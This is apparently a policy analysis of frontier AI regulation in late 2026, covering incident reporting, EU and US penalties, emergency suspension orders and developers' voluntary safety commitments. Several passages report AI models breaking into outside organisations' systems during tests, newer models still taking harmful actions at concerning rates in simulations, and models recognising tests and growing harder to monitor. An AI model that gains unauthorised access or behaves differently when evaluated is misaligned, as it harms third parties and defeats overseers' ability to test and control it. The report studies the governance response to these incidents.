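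Outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents go unreported. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ryan and Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. Reuters, Transluce and other investigators then uncovered several that OpenAI had not made public. This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure was incomplete, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because many of the events may not have been reportable and any official reports would have been confidential.

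Official statistics may not help much. California's first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that developers had a safe year, that nobody was injured, or that developers failed to report incidents. The state should at least publish how many reports it received and how many it judged to be outside the definition.

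A report also gives only the developer's account. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days at its offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI also published a detailed technical report, but the company under investigation shouldn't decide which weeks the investigators can examine.

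The investigation can still produce information that an early report can't contain. After its incidents, Anthropic simulated one of them to test two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates". A regulator would want to know this before a company resumed similar tests, but the American texts don't require developers to report it.

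### The legal risk of reporting

A developer that reports a break-in by its own model gives evidence to people who may sue it. After the Hugging Face disclosure, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay quiet about the wiki. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Even without such pressure, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to classify an unclear event as a research finding that it doesn't have to report.

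The FRONTIER Act could make this worse. State attorneys general who opt in to receive incident reports could also sue developers for penalties under the same section. The section doesn't limit how they can use the reports, so confidentiality would protect developers from publicity but not from lawsuits based on what they reported.

Congress could specify that a report filed on time and in good faith isn't an admission of fault, and that officials can't use its wording as evidence in a penalty case. Investigators could still obtain the underlying logs, and victims could still sue. Developers would lose the protection if they filed late or concealed an incident, so their lawyers would have a reason to advise reporting in doubtful cases.

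## Penalties, orders and investigations

The European Commission can fine a developer and require it to take a model off the market, but as of 6 December 2026 it had announced only requests for information. The United States has no federal penalty specific to frontier models, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under consumer protection law. The FRONTIER Act would add daily fines and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The United Kingdom has no penalty specific to frontier AI.

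### What the Commission can impose

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If its information requests or evaluations reveal a problem, Article 93 lets it require a company to meet the basic duties that apply to all such models, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require the company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The company can instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding and accept in place of further action.

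The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory with €20 million in annual sales could be fined three-quarters of its annual revenue.

To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a company solely for refusing an information request or giving a misleading answer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These fines matter because the company holds most of the evidence.

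OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so it doesn't get the extra year given to models that were on the market before 2 August.

A company that signs the Code of Practice can still be fined, but signing has advantages. The Commission has said that it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other companies can expect more information requests and demands for access. Under the Act, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that breaks the Code loses much of this advantage.

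### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office spent the year before August in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

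The Commission then became more forceful in public. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It sent a second round of requests in November. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

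OpenAI and Anthropic have answered both rounds of requests for information. Regnier declined to say how many incidents they had reported (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced a formal investigation, a finding against either company or a fine.

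### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The main legal obstacle is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to them. An unnamed Commission official reportedly answered that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has customers there.

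Three points support the official's argument. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company has reached the real world, even if nobody intended it to. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks from the development of their models, as well as from their sale and use. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so OpenAI can't easily claim that all its testing took place before release.

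Timing may help the companies more. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude attacked happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a safer case if it examined whether each company's risk assessment and security were adequate after that date, using the break-ins as evidence.

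### Penalties in the American states

California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, and a court sets the amount based on how serious the violation was. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

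California's SB 53 doesn't count each day as a new violation. A company that omitted five required documents might owe $5 million, but leaving a document unpublished for a year would not increase the penalty. The state doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under the law. Its attorney general's reported investigation of OpenAI may lead to the first.

State attorneys general have made more use of older laws. On 14 October, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The case shows that states can act without a frontier AI law, but it concerns harm to individual users and would not settle what a developer must do about catastrophic risk.

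### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The federal government has also turned to consumer protection. On the same day as the states' lawsuit, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

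On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test fits the summer's break-ins well, because Hugging Face was a bystander and had not relied on a promise about OpenAI's tests. The request for marketing materials suggests a more practical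 approach: comparing what each company told customers about safety with its own records.

Even if the FTC wins, its remedies are limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can order the company to change its behaviour, often for 20 years, and then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also removed a common way for the FTC to recover consumers' money. The investigation is therefore more likely to produce evidence, and perhaps a settlement with new security duties, than a large fine. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand for documents, though, and the FTC must go to court to enforce one.

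The administration can also pressure companies in other ways, including through export controls, which it used in June. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must immediately report and fix incidents, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the force. Congress has not set a penalty for ignoring the announcement, but a company under investigation by one of the force's leaders has a reason to comply.

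### Daily fines under the FRONTIER Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would create the first federal penalties specific to frontier models. A developer that violated the transparency and reporting rules would face up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Very large developers that violated the rules on independent verification would face the same maximum. A large developer that operated without a current registration would pay $10,000 a day.

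The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would run the system, couldn't impose these fines. The US Attorney General would have to seek them in court, and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could also sue. A state would normally notify the federal government before suing, and its case would pause if federal lawyers sued over the same violation. States could therefore act if the federal government did nothing, but a federal administration could stall a state's case by filing its own.

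A Senate bill would set a lower maximum. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that in September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day and an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to all of these activities or only part of them, such as access for certain customers. It would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

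The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. If the Secretary served such an order for Model B, the invented company's larger model, the longest timetable would be:

- Day 0: the order takes effect.
- Day 10: the company's last chance to request a hearing.
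- Day 40: the Secretary's deadline for a decision, if the company waited until day 10.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it.
- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it.

A company that requested a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary would appoint the hearing officer and make the final decision.

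A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the current facts. The developer could apply at any time to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. Once the order was final, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

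Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so wilfully could also face a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. These personal penalties might worry an executive more than a fine the company pays.

### General laws in Britain

A British regulator would have to rely on an applicable general law. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches of data protection law. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, which covers some chatbots.

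These maximums are higher than the EU's 3%, but they apply to different violations. If Model B copied a British logistics company's customer records, as in the earlier example, the Information Commissioner could investigate whether the developer had handled personal data unlawfully. The Commissioner would probably have nothing to investigate if only the model's weights were stolen. The Computer Misuse Act is also hard to apply to a model that escapes a test, because the main hacking offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

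### What the penalties would cost one company

The invented company had worldwide revenue of $4 billion last year, or about $11 million a day.

| Penalty | Maximum | Cost to the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $120 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, about two hours' revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation |
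| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $120 million after 120 days |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order (proposed) | $10 million per violation per day | $120 million after 12 days |
| UK | No frontier AI penalty | None |

A company with annual revenue of about $4 billion would need 120 violations in California to owe as much as one maximum fine in the EU, which would be $120 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, it would owe $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation that lasted a year would cost it $365 million, or 9% of revenue, and three simultaneous violations would reach $120 million in 40 days. Because the federal penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, it gives a company a reason to fix a problem quickly. The EU's maximum fine depends on revenue, so a developer with revenue of $100 billion could be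 fined $3 billion there, but under the federal bill it would pay the same daily amount as a much smaller company.

### Which penalty would change a release decision

Suppose the company has promised in its framework to let an outside team test Model B's safeguards, and the test will take another 60 days. Model B would earn $2 million a day more in profit than the model it replaces, so skipping the test would add $120 million in profit.

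California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals half a day of that extra profit. The EU's maximum fine would cancel the gain only if the company were certain to receive it; at a one-in-four chance, the expected cost is $30 million. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would total $60 million over the 60 days if the government noticed at once and a court imposed the maximum. On these figures, none of the three penalties alone would be enough to make the company wait.

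An order to stop selling is different because it cuts off further profit. If the Secretary suspended Model B ten days after release, the company would have gained only $20 million. If it then ignored the order, it would risk $10 million a day in penalties to earn $2 million a day.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. Customers may leave a company that has broken a safety promise, investors may sue, and the next regulator may trust it less. Many executives also obey the law without working out the odds. Still, the calculation suggests that fines at these levels work best where complying costs much less than the penalty, as with a requirement to publish a document.

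Skipping a promised test would not normally justify an emergency order, since the bill reserves those for imminent catastrophic risk. An injunction may matter more here. The US Attorney General and participating states could ask a court to force a developer to comply, and a judge might keep Model B off the market until the outside team had finished. In the EU, the power to restrict or withdraw a model could have a similar effect, although the Act has no fast provisional order for general-purpose models.

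### Whether regulators can build a case

A company will discount a penalty if it doesn't expect the regulator to prove the violation. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in its safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in that unit. METR needed more than eleven weeks to investigate one question at one company, and the AI Office is now reading answers from more than 30 companies.

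The Commission also has to decide whether companies' answers are true. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is the right priority, because almost everything the Commission knows about the summer's incidents comes from the companies, their victims or journalists, and fines based on a company's own account will punish candid companies more often than secretive ones.

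The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary better information, including IVO reports and unredacted documents. But the fees it charges developers would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund investigators separately.

The evidence for an emergency order would be even harder to assemble. Officials would have to judge a model's abilities from tests that newer models often recognise, and estimate what attackers would do with it. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, which gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish any. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring an assessment before every final order.

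### For and against emergency powers

The case for emergency powers is that a fine comes too late to prevent harm. If someone found a simple way to make Model B give step-by-step help with a pathogen, and the company refused to take the model down, every day of litigation would give more people the chance to use that method. A regulator can't undo the harm, and a company that caused a large enough disaster couldn't pay for the damage.

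The export controls on Mythos and Fable also showed that the executive branch will restrict models without such a law, and without a published test, a fixed end date or a dedicated hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require reasons, time limits and notice to Congress within three days. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could be better off under the Act than they are now.

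One objection is that officials will sometimes be wrong. Suspending Model B would leave hospitals and banks that use it for defence more exposed while attackers used other models. The bill's wording makes mistakes more likely, because it counts a catastrophic risk as imminent if the risk is "present", even if the harm could be years away. Many powerful models might meet that test. Limiting orders to cases where serious harm is likely within weeks would confine the power to the emergencies it is meant for.

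Developers also object to the delay. If competitors release new models every few weeks, a 45-day suspension can make a company lose its lead even if the Secretary then admits the mistake, and the bill provides no compensation. Allowing a judge to review a provisional order within a week would reduce the damage and still let the government act first.

Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the bill requires final orders to be published but not provisional ones. An administration could threaten a company with a secret 45-day suspension while negotiating a military contract with it. The concern is plausible, since Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. That is the company's own description, and its models' behaviour gave officials real grounds to investigate, but outsiders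 can't easily tell political motives from legitimate ones.

The exclusivity clause would not fully prevent misuse either. It covers only actions the government takes, at least in substantial part, because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to avoid the hearing and deadlines could go back to export controls and say they were restricting a model to keep it from foreign users.

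## What voluntary commitments add, and whether developers keep them

Before any of these penalties existed, the leading developers had promised governments much of what the laws now require. They made promises to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and to the White House again in September 2026, and many also wrote their own safety frameworks. Their record of keeping these promises is mixed, and several have weakened the most costly one, to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous.

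### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

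The July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the leader's. In September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

The Seoul commitments, which 20 companies signed, added limits. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. It also promised that, in extreme cases, it would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish frameworks setting this out by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Late in 2025, eight of the 20 still had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)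 counted at least 12 companies with frameworks. More than half of them had announced theirs in 2025, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept the commitment.

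### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

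Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, or eight points out of a possible 48, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores probably understate what the companies did. They hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company that protects its weights well has good reasons not to explain how. Some signatories hardly develop models. Meta scored zero on weight security, but it was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time.

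The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, perhaps because they took the commitments more seriously or because large developers publish more. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, for example after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment. The White House had set up no way to monitor compliance in 2023.

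### Late and missing model reports

Outsiders can check the promise of public reporting more easily, because they can see whether a report has appeared. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework.

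OpenAI's explanation fits the wording of the July 2023 commitments, but it also shows how easily a company could avoid them. Google's explanation is less convincing, because the company had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and the public was already using it. No government could penalise any of the three companies for a late or missing report.

In California, a late report can now cost a large developer up to $1 million. The Midas Project's September complaint about OpenAI concerned missing risk assessments, which suggests future disputes may be more about what a report contains than when it appears.

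### The position in 2026

In the most recent broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts graded nine companies' safety practices in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

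The leaders' grades have improved slightly. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, according to *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. By December 2025, the top three companies had a C+ or a C, but every company got a D or an F for its plans to control superintelligent AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Small changes mean little because the grades reflect expert judgement and the institute has added companies over time. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation. The index is better evidence of how companies compare than of how many promises they have broken.

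The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* records that the same four companies have also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models since 2024.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

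Anthropic made one of the clearest of these commitments in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It also said a single company couldn't meet some of the requirements for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable states, without government help. The new policy relies more on published goals and regular risk reports, such as the August report that METR reviewed.

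The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by Anthropic would not have stopped OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the main difference is that a pause was then a distant possibility. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. This doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the promise to avoid having to keep it, and the old policy would also have let it continue if its safeguards were good enough. Still, a regulator can't rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it may soon have to keep it.

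On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and its organisers cited the February decision. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same centre, reports that more than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised a record sum of over $81 billion, so dropping the promise evidently didn't deter many investors.

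Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly. This is more honest than an absolute promise the company doesn't expect to keep, but it means the least careful developer can lower OpenAI's standard too.

### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Recent reports list SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

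- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they don't hack or access computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they identify.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
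- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text allows that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the Accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

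On the same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gives developers no new duties.

The four layers resemble how banks manage risk, with one team running the controls, others checking them and the board overseeing both. But banks also have government supervisors who can inspect their records and punish failures. Without a supervisor, much depends on the board committee, whose power will vary by company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he could replace directors who tried to block a release.

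The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's task force met the six companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarised a Semafor report, the companies also agreed to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review how well they keep the Accord, both by 31 January. They have not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls will monitor.

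The order of these deadlines is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but would then be judging its own advice. There is no penalty for missing a deadline.

| Commitment | Signatories | When companies were to act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
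| White House, 2023 | 16 | Immediately | Whatever the companies publish |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Frameworks by February 2025 | Whether a framework exists and what it promises |
| The Accord, 2026 | 6 | 31 December 2026 and January 2027 | Little, unless companies publish the results |

### How promises turn into law

Lawmakers often find it easier to require what companies have already agreed to do. California and New York require frameworks that cover risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights, all of which appeared in the 2023 or Seoul commitments. A developer that had promised a framework in Seoul would struggle to argue that a law requiring one was unworkable.

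Laws can also come before voluntary commitments. Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, more than two months before the Accord. For signatories that count as large developers under Illinois law, the Accord mainly moves an outside check from 2028 to 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, that would establish outside or government testing.

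SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in one can violate the law, but a company can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Even if that policy still included the promise to pause, California might be unable to enforce it under that part of SB 53. The state could close this gap by treating any policy a large developer publishes on catastrophic risk as part of that developer's framework.

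A public promise is also a claim, so the FTC could treat a false promise as deceptive. Deception would be hard to prove if the company meant what it said at the time and later changed its policy openly, as Anthropic did. Securities law is stricter in one respect, because investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the documents it files to sell new shares without proving that it intended to deceive them. Anthropic's disclosure about its threshold appeared in such a filing, so the company had a strong legal reason to make it accurate.

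Promises can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. At the time of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to Basu, David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

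There is little evidence so far that voluntary commitments prevent regulation. President Biden imposed his reporting duty three months after the 2023 commitments, and members of Congress published new bills within weeks of the Accord. Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law more than three years after the first commitments, but it is hard to tell whether the commitments contributed to that or whether lobbying and ordinary disagreement explain it.

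### Speed and competition

Supporters of voluntary rules say that companies can update them faster than a legislature can amend a law. The Accord supports this claim. Less than 11 weeks after Hugging Face announced its break-in, the Accord's signatories promised to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways, and they are due to have auditors by the end of the year. By contrast, most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would take effect 18 months after it became law.

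But companies that sign commitments quickly may be slow to carry them out. More than a year after promising to secure their model weights, many of the 2023 signatories could show no public evidence that they had done so. Companies can also weaken voluntary rules as fast as they strengthen them, without a vote or a public hearing.

Competition seems to weaken some promises much more than others. Between 2024 and 2026, more companies published frameworks and the leaders' grades rose a little, but four of them weakened their commitments to pause. A company that pauses could lose its lead, while writing a framework takes staff time. The Accord's signatories commit to controls and audits but not to delaying a model, so they may well keep most of their commitments.

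A company could instead promise to pause if its main competitors did the same. This would answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, but each company would need a reliable way to check that the others had stopped training. American companies would also need to make sure the agreement didn't break antitrust law.

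## Congress, the states and the White House: who will set the American rules

California already regulates frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The White House and some members of Congress want a single federal standard instead. The hardest question in the negotiations has been whether states could still impose stricter rules.

### Ceilings and floors

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can set a federal ceiling, which displaces stricter state rules so that developers need to do only what Congress requires, or a federal floor, which sets a national minimum and lets states demand more.

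The difference matters for the retailer in the earlier example, which has huge sales but has trained only one frontier model. From 2028, Illinois will require a company of that size to have a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The FRONTIER Act would put the retailer in its lowest tier, which requires neither. Illinois could still insist on the audit if the Act were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

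A president can't preempt a state law just by ordering it. Congress can do so by statute, a federal agency can with powers Congress has given it, and a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

### The December 2025 order

The administration's allies first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

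President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells federal agencies to act against state laws until one exists:

- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
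- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on it lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

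The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemptive federal statute that would leave in place state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and rules on states' own use of AI.

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026 through an internal memo, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier AI laws, and the department's known cases concern other subjects. The department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the order criticises for banning "algorithmic discrimination", but Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled. In August the department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). It has since set up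 a second AI task force, but that one coordinates enforcement against people who misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

A case against SB 53 would probably rest on one of two arguments in the order. The first is that state laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. That became harder to argue in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork rule that mostly affected farms outside the state. The second is that forcing a company to publish information can violate its freedom of speech. The speech argument looks more promising, because a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk involves judgement as well as facts. But the leading developers already publish such assessments voluntarily, so they would have trouble showing that the law makes them say something they don't believe.

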